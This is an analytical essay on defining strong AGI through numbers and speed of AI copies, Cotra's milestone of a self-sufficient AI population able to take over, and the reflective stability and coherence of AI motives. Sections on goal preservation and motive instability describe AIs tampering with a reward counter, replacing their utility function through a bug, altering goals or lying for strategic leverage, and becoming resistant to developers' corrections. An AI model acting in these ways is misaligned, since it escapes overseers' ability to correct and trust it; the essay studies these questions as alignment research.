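A company can estimate how many copies of an AI it can run by dividing the computing power it has set aside for them by the amount each copy uses. A larger model needs more computation for each word, and a faster copy produces more words per second, so increasing either size or speed reduces the number of copies.

In *Compute Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 500 words a second, which he takes to be 50 times human thinking speed. The company would have computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, so the copies would run on the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, or a little more than one each. Dean warns that this part of his forecast depends heavily on AI progressing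 as fast as it does in the scenario.

The example system has the same two numbers, but it is a more impressive AI because its 50 is a task speed, while Dean's is a thinking speed.

A million copies at 500 words a second produce 500 million words a second in total. If the hardware were equally efficient at every speed, a company could use the same capacity to run 50 million copies at human speed. The number of copies that can run therefore depends on how fast each one runs.

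The number of copies that can be run also grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies of a model today would pay for more than a million copies of it in five years.

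Defining strong AGI by its number of copies is awkward because a model could go from 1,000 copies to a million without any change to its weights, its skills or the conflicts among its drives. Genewein and colleagues note that the number of copies may grow more slowly in practice, because newer models may need more computing power and companies may prefer to use what they have for research. But even a slower increase would reflect changes in data centres rather than in the AI's mind.

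### A million copies at 50 times human speed

In one day, each copy of the example system does as much as a person would in 50 days of non-stop work. A million copies do 50 million person-days of work, or about 137,000 person-years. But people sleep and take weekends off, so if a working year has 2,000 hours, the copies do 600,000 working years in a day. That is as much as 219 million full-time employees do on an average day, and the United States employs fewer people than that.

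These totals weight every hour of work equally, but hours of research are rarely equally useful. If one scientist could solve a problem in 50 years, 50 scientists usually can't solve it in one year. Some of them would repeat each other's work, some would wait for a colleague's result, and all of them would spend time in meetings.

In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the number of coders by some factor is worth roughly as much as multiplying their speed by the square root of that factor. A hundred times as many coders are worth a tenfold increase in speed, and a million copies of one coder are worth a thousandfold increase. This is a modelling assumption about coding in AI research, and other work could divide up better or worse. Translating a million unrelated letters, for example, can be divided almost perfectly among copies.

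If the rule holds, increasing speed adds more effective labour than increasing the number of copies by the same factor. The million copies at 50 times human speed count as 1,000 × 50, or 50,000 people. The same capacity used to run 50 million copies at human speed would count as only about 7,000 people. A definition that multiplied speed by the number of copies would treat the two cases as equal.

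Even a very fast workforce has to wait for the parts of a project that it can't speed up. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, to calculate the effect. If a share *p* of a project goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90 days of a 100-day project are desk work, an AI working at 50 times human speed finishes that part in 1.8 days. The other 10 days, which might go to growing cells or waiting for a supplier, don't change. The project then takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the project will never take less than 10 days.

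| Share of the project that goes 50 times faster | Speed-up of the whole project | Most that any speed could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

*AI 2027* allows for such limits. In the story, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that do as much as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that this makes the company's progress on algorithms only four times faster. Amdahl's law gives the same result if the AI does three quarters of the work almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Later, 300,000 copies of a better model think about 50 times as fast as people and make progress on algorithms about 50 times faster. By then each copy is also better at research than any human, but the shortage of computing power for experiments still slows the company.

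These are the forecasters' judgements, not measurements, but they show how much even people who expect very rapid progress discount the raw labour. Computing power is a second kind of limit. In the scenario, about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. When the AIs make algorithmic progress ten times faster, overall progress becomes only about five times faster, because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate.

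The share of work that can't go faster can change, though. Eli Lifland points out in the AI Futures Project's post that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power for experiments. A drug company with that much AI labour could spend far more effort on choosing which compounds to test. People plan projects around the cost of human labour, and might plan differently if labour were nearly free. Amdahl's law gives the gain for the old plan, so it can understate the gain from a new one.

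### Whether quantity can replace quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

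The example system is a speed superintelligence at desk work, and it may be a collective one if its copies work well together. Nothing in its description makes it a quality superintelligence, since each copy is only as skilled as a good professional.

Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must also take less time, perhaps a tenth as long. A group of 50,000 experts, for instance, would supply 500,000 person-years of labour. The example system can supply that much in under four days, or needs about 16 days if we apply the square-root rule to both the experts and the copies. It therefore has far more labour than it needs to meet the bar within a year, but it is unclear whether any amount of professional-level work would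 add up to what the experts would achieve.

Genewein and colleagues accept that running more instances doesn't make any single model more intelligent, but they think millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would probably amount to superintelligence.

The opposing view is that a mind that lacks some ability will still lack it at any speed. A million people who know no Finnish can't translate a Finnish poem in an afternoon, though they could with a year and a good library, because people can learn languages. The objection therefore depends largely on whether the AI can acquire the ability it lacks. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. A million copies with that weakness might all keep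 making the same mistake.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI and the nature of minds, has applied a similar argument to AI research. He accepts that AI can speed up much of the work laboratories do, but doubts that it will greatly speed up finding the ideas AGI still requires. In his view, giving researchers ten times as many free hours doesn't produce such ideas ten times as fast. Most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one in a lifetime, and those who succeed have usually struggled with a subject for years and know it deeply.

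The rarity of such ideas is not a strong objection on its own, because enough attempts make a rare success likely. If a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key idea, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. The need for a long struggle isn't decisive either, since a copy that works 50 times as fast as a person gets through 20 years of thinking in under five months. Benson-Tilsen's argument is much stronger if the copies lack something the discovery requires, because then no number of attempts would succeed. The attempts may also be far from independent, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same errors.

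Another reply argues that the work of implementing ideas, rather than a shortage of them, holds research back. On this view, plenty of people have promising ideas about AGI, but turning an idea into a working program takes so much work that most never get a proper test. If AIs could build and test prototypes by themselves, a researcher might go ten times faster without having any more ideas. Benson-Tilsen answers that AIs are good at implementing familiar ideas and much worse at implementing new ones.

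Making many attempts is most useful when answers are easy to check. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, provides an early example. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, close to the eight-hour human score, partly because the method used ran several attempts and kept the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic excluded one task because a model could so easily succeed at it by luck that including it would have overstated the benefit of repeated attempts.

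Without automatic scoring, somebody has to find the one good answer among the bad ones. If a human expert needs an hour to judge each proposal, judging a million of them takes 500 working years. AIs can do the judging only if they can recognise a good idea that they would seldom have produced. Lifland estimated that AIs that code well with tests and clear instructions would need about six months of further progress to work from only a vague description of the project. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimated about 18 months.

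The results of 2026 fit this pattern. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks, or more than 35,000 lines a day. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Both cases involve a lot of output and an easy way to catch errors, since programmers can compare the new version of Bun with the old one and Lean rejects faulty proofs. But neither case shows how much of the success came from speed and the number of copies, and how much from the quality of the models.

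The mathematical proofs of 2026 also count against the strongest version of the view Benson-Tilsen set out in early 2025. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and this proof presumably needed more than routine work. Still, human researchers reportedly choose the problems and supply the first strategies. Benson-Tilsen was mainly concerned with ideas about how minds work, which no program can check the way Lean checks a proof.

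Division of labour could fill other gaps. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather his own food. A group of specialists can do things that an equal number of generalists can't. Developers could train one copy of an AI in a narrow subject and then run as many duplicates as they need, whereas each new human specialist has to train from the beginning. An AI manager could also communicate directly with every worker, which would reduce the need for middle managers.

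So far, though, groups of AI agents gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists in these groups are often the same general model with different instructions. They consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from the differences among their members.

### A population that needs no humans

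Cotra's own proposed milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This milestone doesn't include a speed or a number of copies.

To pass, the AIs would have to repair their power supply and data centres. At first they could make room for more copies by improving their software, but the improvements would eventually run out. After that they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that became scarce, and cope with any pollution or heat from their industry.

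The example system would fail this test despite its million copies, because it does only desk work and would shut down when the power stations did. A much smaller population with its own robots and factories could pass. Speed wouldn't help the example system much either, because a copy that designs a replacement electrical transformer in minutes still needs something to build and install it.

Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, requires AIs to be working throughout the supply chain as well as capable of the work. If AIs could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the milestone would not be met. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as AIs can do the work, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. In early 2026 she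 thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

She chose the milestone because she wants to know when AI systems could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, since AIs might seize control while they still depended on people for physical work.

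The milestone also constrains the AIs' motives, because they must be able to keep a whole industrial economy going for a very long time. This takes more cooperation than a million separate office jobs, and the population wouldn't last if its copies kept abandoning the power stations for other projects. But it doesn't follow that each AI must have a coherent goal system, or one that it would keep on reflection. People with conflicting and changeable motives have kept electricity grids running for more than a century.

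## What reflective stability means and how motives can lack it

A population of AIs that kept itself going for decades would have many chances to rewrite its members or replace them with new models. Whether its motives survived those changes would depend partly on their reflective stability. Yudkowsky defines an agent as reflectively stable "in some regard" if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard.

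The word "only" makes this a demanding standard. An expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan whose expected results are good enough. Suppose its threshold is 100 paperclips, and it can build either another satisficer, which it expects to make 120, or a maximiser, which it expects to make a million. It would accept either plan. Yudkowsky calls the satisficer reflectively consistent, because it approves of a successor like itself, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of one that works quite differently.

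The phrase "in some regard" matters too, because an agent can be stable in its goals but unstable in how it makes decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the example of causal decision theory, a rule for choosing acts by what they cause. It does badly in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a fortune in a sealed box only if it expected the agent to take just that box and leave the smaller sum next to it. An agent that follows the rule takes both and finds the box empty. If it could prepare in advance, it would replace the rule but still want money.

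Demski and colleagues add that any claim of reflective stability is relative to the changes an AI can make. An AI that can change only its hardware has trivially stable motives, but it might rewrite several of them if it had access to its weights.

### Why an agent usually keeps its goal

The standard argument for stability concerns an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. Call the function U and suppose it counts paperclips. The agent could replace U with U′, which counts thumbtacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, explain why it normally won't. When the agent makes the choice it still has U, so it compares the two futures by how many paperclips each contains. If it expects a million paperclips from keeping U and ten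 from adopting U′, it keeps U. In general, it switches only if:

E[U | adopt U′] > E[U | keep U]

Here E[U | adopt U′] is the value of U that the agent expects if it adopts U′. The number of thumbtacks isn't part of the comparison.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected advanced AI systems of any design to have a "drive" to protect their utility functions, meaning a tendency they will have unless designers counteract it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser, for example, will drop its plan to buy a wire factory if it finds cheaper wire. Bostrom thinks keeping its final goals could matter more to a software agent than survival, because an agent that can copy itself exactly doesn't need any particular copy to last. One of a million copies could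 accept deletion if the others kept the same goal.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds that it depends on two conditions. The agent must foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour, and it must judge the future by its current utility function. The paper illustrates the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets the agent send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

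Suppose the agent would get an average reward of 0.6 if it keeps playing properly and 0.1 if it sends the command, since it would then stop trying to win. If it meets both conditions, it compares 0.6 with 0.1 and leaves its utility function alone. If it scores each future by the function it would have at the time, it compares 0.6 with the 1 its new function would give, and sends the command. If it doesn't foresee the effect on its play, it expects 0.6 either way, so it might send the command for some trivial reason.

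Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of his design would not modify its utility function. His agent modifies itself only if doing so is strictly better, so it stays unchanged in a tie. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard showed that at least one of the best available plans involves no self-modification. They show that, for agents that meet their conditions, essentially none of the best plans involve self-modification. The difference between these results is much like that between reflective consistency and reflective stability.

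All these results assume an agent that already has a utility function. They explain why a settled goal would last, but not how a system with unsettled drives would come to have one. The example system has no single utility function for judging a proposed change.

### When changing a goal serves the goal

According to Miller and colleagues, adopting U′ can score better by the standard of U because other agents sometimes respond to the goal itself. If they responded only to behaviour, a paperclip maximiser could keep U and behave like a thumbtack maximiser whenever that led to more paperclips. Adopting U′ normally helps only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function.

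In one of their examples, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, which values the two outcomes at 10 and 2. The AI promises her a reward if she is nice, though giving it would lower the AI's utility by 3. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by keeping the reward, so Alice doesn't believe the promise and is mean. But if the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise would be terrible for it, she believes it. The AI then ends up with 7 instead of 2, measured by its original function. Threats work the same way. Omohundro suggested that an AI might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off.

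An AI could also change its motives to influence what others do. An AI that has to split $100 with someone could make itself hate getting less than $80, although if two AIs bargaining with each other both did this, they would get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total number.

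Becoming completely honest isn't always an advantage, though. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. An AI that can't lie will say its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a destroyed castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 2, the honest AI loses 5 on average. An AI known to be capable of lying loses only 2, because attackers can't rely on what it says and raid the fields in either case.

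Bostrom lists further reasons an agent might change its goals. It might want to become the kind of agent that values compassion for its own sake. It might also delete a part of its utility function if storing that part would take more resources than it is likely to be worth. People also change their values knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now.

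A series of changes can end badly even if the agent has good reason to make each one. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new function, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. When it formed the alliance, it could have prevented this by giving itself a lasting aversion to any change that its original function would reject, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

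How often an AI has reason to change its utility function depends on how powerful its rivals are. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than any other agent to keep its utility function. They think AIs competing fiercely with equals might give up almost all of their original utility functions for ones suited to survival.

### Trusting a successor

In the examples so far, the agent can predict what its successor will do. But if an AI could predict every decision of a more intelligent successor, it would hardly need to build one. It has to trust the successor for more general reasons.

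Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of the model runs into a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

Imagine an AI that takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe. All its proofs use one fixed set of axioms and rules, T. The AI wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. Since it can't list the successor's actions in advance, it needs the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

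In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. So if T could prove this implication for every X, it could prove everything, including that dangerous actions are safe.

To see why, let X be "pressing this button is safe". Logicians have ways to construct sentences that refer to themselves, so they can construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then X is true". The argument then has four steps:

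1. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S. Combined with S itself, this gives a proof of X. So if T proves S, T proves X, and T is powerful enough to establish this by itself.
2. Suppose T can also prove the principle the AI needs, "if T proves X, then X is true". Putting this together with step 1, T can prove "if T proves S, then X is true".
3. But that sentence is S, so T has now proved S.
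4. By step 1, T also proves X.

Nothing in the argument depends on what the button does. T would "prove" that pressing it is safe even if it launched a missile.

The AI therefore can't approve a successor that uses the same axioms, at least not in this way. It can approve one with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could only approve an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

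Stuart Armstrong observed that an agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs doesn't face this obstacle. Demski and colleagues have sketched proofs that certain agents of this kind would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's rewards depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. For more realistic agents, which make decisions one at a time, the proofs also assume that each agent has no trouble coordinating with itself.

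This second assumption can fail. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one, even though it wants the same thing both times and pressing green twice would pay more. Demski and colleagues admit that their simplest proof relies too heavily on ruling out such cases. The agent in the proof trusts its later decisions only because it is assumed to think its own decisions are good.

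An AI might instead test its successors. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. They construct a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the test may be wrong up to a third of the time. A test can succeed if there are finitely many candidates and each runs for a limited time, but it then measures only what happens within those limits. The paper also describes a chain of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

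These results describe worst cases, and they rule out only a general guarantee. Programmers often prove useful facts about particular programs, and founders hand over companies to people about whom they can prove nothing. An AI that wanted to pass on its motives might succeed many times and still lose them at some point.

### Five properties that people run together

People who call an agent's motives "stable" may mean any of five properties. For each property, the table gives an example of how an agent can have it and lack another.

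| Property | What it requires | A case that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | At any one time, and in any one context, the agent's choices fit a single ranking | A critic's clear ranking of films changes completely every year, so it lacks persistence |
| Persistence over time | The motives stay the same unless the agent deliberately changes them | A diner has always preferred soup to salad, salad to pie, and pie to soup, so his preferences lack consistency |
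| Unity across contexts | The same motives operate in every setting | A smoker craves cigarettes at home, at work and on holiday but would gladly lose the craving, so it lacks endorsement |
| Endorsement on reflection | After examining its motives, the agent would not want to change them | An AI approves of its caution but behaves cautiously only in some settings without realising it, so its caution lacks unity |
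| Preservation through self-change | The motives survive when the agent edits itself or builds a successor | A program copies itself exactly, including drives it would remove if it knew how, so these lack endorsement |

None of the five properties guarantees any of the others, except that unity implies persistence if we count different times as different contexts. Motives that are the same in every context then can't change over time. Persistence still wouldn't imply unity, because a judge can be strict in court and indulgent at home for 40 years.

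Some of the properties imply others under extra conditions. Consistent preferences lead to endorsement if an agent has a utility function, meets Everitt and colleagues' two conditions, and has nothing to gain from changing its goal. (Mathematical arguments known as coherence theorems are meant to show that capable agents must have consistent preferences.) Endorsement leads to preservation if the agent controls every change to itself and predicts the results correctly. But an AI that values its own caution could lose it by retraining itself to write better code, if it didn't notice that the training also made it less cautious.

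Reflective stability combines endorsement with preservation, and Yudkowsky's two descriptions of it emphasize different parts. His definition concerns the successors an agent will actually build. He also says that someone is reflectively stable if their current way of thinking makes it seem unacceptable not to think that way. An agent that makes mistakes could fit the second description without fitting the first.

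In these terms, the example system lacks unity and endorsement, although each of its instances may have consistent preferences that persist until its job ends.

### Two contexts and two successors

A lack of unity among motives can undermine reflective stability. Suppose a model has two motives, research and caution. When it works on a project, it gives research a weight of 0.8 and caution a weight of 0.2. When it reviews a project, the weights are reversed. It can build one of two successors: A, which offers 10 units of research and 2 of caution, or B, which offers 3 of research and 9 of caution. Using the weighted totals, the model prefers A by 8.4 to 4.2 when it is working and B by 7.8 to 3.6 when it is reviewing.

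| Context | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 | A |
| Review | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 | B |

An instance in the work context would build A. An instance in the review context that found A running would replace it with B, and the next instance in the work context would bring A back. Neither instance has made a mistake, and each has consistent preferences. Each might count as reflectively stable by itself, since it chooses the successor that better fits its own weights. But the model as a whole is not reflectively stable, because the successor it builds depends on which context it is in.

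Averaging the weights doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because both are worth 6 when research and caution each have a weight of 0.5. If research has weight *w* and caution has weight 1 − *w*, A is worth 2 + 8*w* and B is worth 9 − 6*w*. A is therefore better when *w* is above 0.5, and B is better when it is below.

A different successor might be acceptable in both contexts. Suppose successor C offers 7 units of each, so it is worth 7 whatever the weights. If A and B kept replacing each other and ran for equal time, the average value would be 6.3 by the work weights and 5.7 by the review weights. Instances in both contexts would therefore prefer C to this alternation. But an instance in the work context that could build A and stop anyone from replacing it would get 8.4, so it would have no reason to accept C.

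### How motives become unstable

The online essay *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that most things in a mind don't last, so motives that keep shaping its goals must do something that makes them last. Motives can fail to last for at least five reasons.

Conflict between motives is the most familiar source of instability. Bostrom notes that human goals can be inconsistent and that people may want to change some of them to reduce the inconsistency. But conflict doesn't always make motives unstable, since an agent may prefer to live with it, as a father torn between his work and his children might.

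Motives that depend on context can be unstable even if no instance experiences a conflict. In the example with two successors, an instance that only does research would have no reason to suspect that the model has different priorities in other contexts. The instances would have to compare their choices to discover the problem.

Changes in an agent's concepts can also unsettle its goals. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to translate its goal when it changes its ontology, its inventory of what exists. Imagine an AI that aims to preserve every species and assumes that species are sharply separate. It then learns of a chain of populations in which neighbours can interbreed but the populations at the two ends can't. Its goal no longer determines how many species there are to preserve. Several new versions of the goal would fit the old one equally well, and the AI can't use the old goal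 to choose between them, because the old goal assumed that species are sharply separate.

Learning may change motives more directly. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes five parts of a learning agent that self-modification can alter: the hypotheses it can represent, the algorithm that updates it, the rule it uses to accept edits, its memory, and the source of its rewards. A change that improves the agent's performance now can make it worse at learning from later corrections. Its motives might then become fixed while its developers still want to change them.

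An agent can learn without changing what it is trying to do. A doctor who prescribes a different drug after reading about a new trial still wants to cure her patients. Everitt and colleagues likewise treat an ordinary learning algorithm as following a single policy, even though its behavior changes as it learns, because the policy already specifies how to respond to experience.

An agent can also be wrong about its own goals. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. If someone trains as a surgeon because she thinks she wants to help people, and later learns she mainly wanted prestige, her belief about her goal has changed, but the goal may not have.

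Observers can make the same mistake about an AI. Suppose developers build an AI to achieve some result, with an internal counter that records its progress. The AI discovers that it can raise the count by tampering with the counter, and stops pursuing the result. It seems to have abandoned its goal, contrary to the standard argument. Miller and colleagues think a better description is that the developers were mistaken about the goal, which was always to maximise the number on the counter, in which case the AI's motives were stable the whole time.

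Stable motives can be bad, and a note attached to Yudkowsky's definition anticipates that some people may therefore want AIs to be reflectively unstable. But an unstable AI could just as easily replace a good goal with a bad one. It matters more which of an AI's properties are stable. Demski and colleagues are interested in AIs that would not want to interfere when people try to modify them. If that property were stable in a paperclip maximiser, the AI would let its developers give it a different goal, even though it could then expect fewer paperclips.

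## Whether difficult tasks require a coherent goal system

The example system does expert work even though its drives conflict. Many people who worry about AI doubt that a real system could do this for long. They expect conflicting drives to waste effort, so they think whatever makes an AI more capable will also make its goals more coherent.

### Paying to go in a circle

The best-known argument for this link is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Nobody could score the toppings to match these preferences, because onions would have to score higher than themselves.

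Suppose this person has a mushroom pizza and will pay $1 for any topping she likes better. She pays $1 to swap the mushrooms for pineapple, $1 to swap the pineapple for onions, and $1 to swap the onions for mushrooms. She now has the pizza she started with and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump, which Joe Carlsmith defines as a series of actions that returns you to your starting point with less money.

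A capable AI presumably wouldn't fall for this. If developers reward it for results, training will discourage strategies that go in circles. If it can edit itself, it can notice that it has lost $3 and change its preferences. The conclusion is that advanced AI will have consistent preferences and therefore act as if it were maximising a single utility function.

This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to avoid circles as short and costly as the one with the pizza. But we can't infer from it what they will want instead. The pizza eater can break the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and her favourite topping afterwards depends on which one she reverses. She could also keep all three preferences and refuse to trade again after going round once.

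### How little consistency rules out

Whether a series of choices goes in a circle depends on what the person cares about. A man who flies to Paris for a weekend returns to where he started with less money, but he has had the weekend he wanted.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based a general objection on this. His post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* begins with the standard claim that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply, summarises his objection in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary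 sense. The reply accepts the logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the first premise with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes an invented utility function that assigns 1 if it makes exactly the twitches it does make, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise.

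We can do the same for the example system. Its utility function could assign value to helpfulness in conversations, knowledge in laboratories and finished work on long jobs. If the setting is part of the outcome, these preferences are no more inconsistent than wanting coffee in the morning and wine in the evening. But such a function only restates what the system does in settings we have already observed. We can't use it to predict what the system would do in a new one, and making such predictions is the main reason people ask about an AI's goals.

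The exploitation argument supports a worrying conclusion only if we also assume that the AI cares about how the world turns out, rather than about which actions it takes along the way. Training may well make this true. For example, a system rewarded for profit at the end of the year gets no credit for the steps it took to earn it. But this assumption is about how companies train AI, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of consistent preferences.

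### Preferences with gaps

The mathematical result that people usually have in mind is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
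- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that nothing in this theorem is about losing money or following dominated strategies. Writers also cite Dutch book arguments, which do involve guaranteed losses but only constrain how strongly an agent believes things, not what it wants. Another result they cite, the complete class theorem, is about dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Only money-pump arguments connect exploitation to the four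 axioms, and they depend on assumptions about how an agent makes its choices.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if you add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. That person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Their preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

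An agent with such a gap seems easy to exploit. Suppose it can take the egg and a dollar now, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then take the egg, ending up with a dollar less than it could have had.

But the agent can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it takes the album at the second choice. If the agent's preferences don't go in circles and it knows which choices are coming, it never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule. It would not have turned down an option if both later ones were worse, so at least one acceptable option is always left.

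The rule doesn't help the pizza eater, whose preferences are circular. But Thornley notes that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Some writers reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to commit in advance to choices that fill them, and that doing so would gradually make it a utility maximiser. The agent has a strong reason to make such commitments if it judges each trade separately, but much less reason if it remembers what it has refused.

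Memory is a weak point for an AI with many copies. If one copy of the example system turns down the egg with a dollar and another later accepts the egg alone, together they have lost a dollar, though neither has broken the rule. To avoid this, the copies would need to share a record of refused offers, which is much less demanding than sharing a goal.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) write that such gaps in preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and argue that decision theory should change to give useful advice to agents who have them. A system with incomplete preferences might therefore do its job well, even though it has several aims and no fixed rule for trading one off against another.

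### Pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks critics have taken these objections too far. Even if consistency does not rule out any behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely. An agent may also look consistent from the outside while having an internal conflict.

She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car moves, but the second couple has a reason to resolve the disagreement and will probably drive off eventually.

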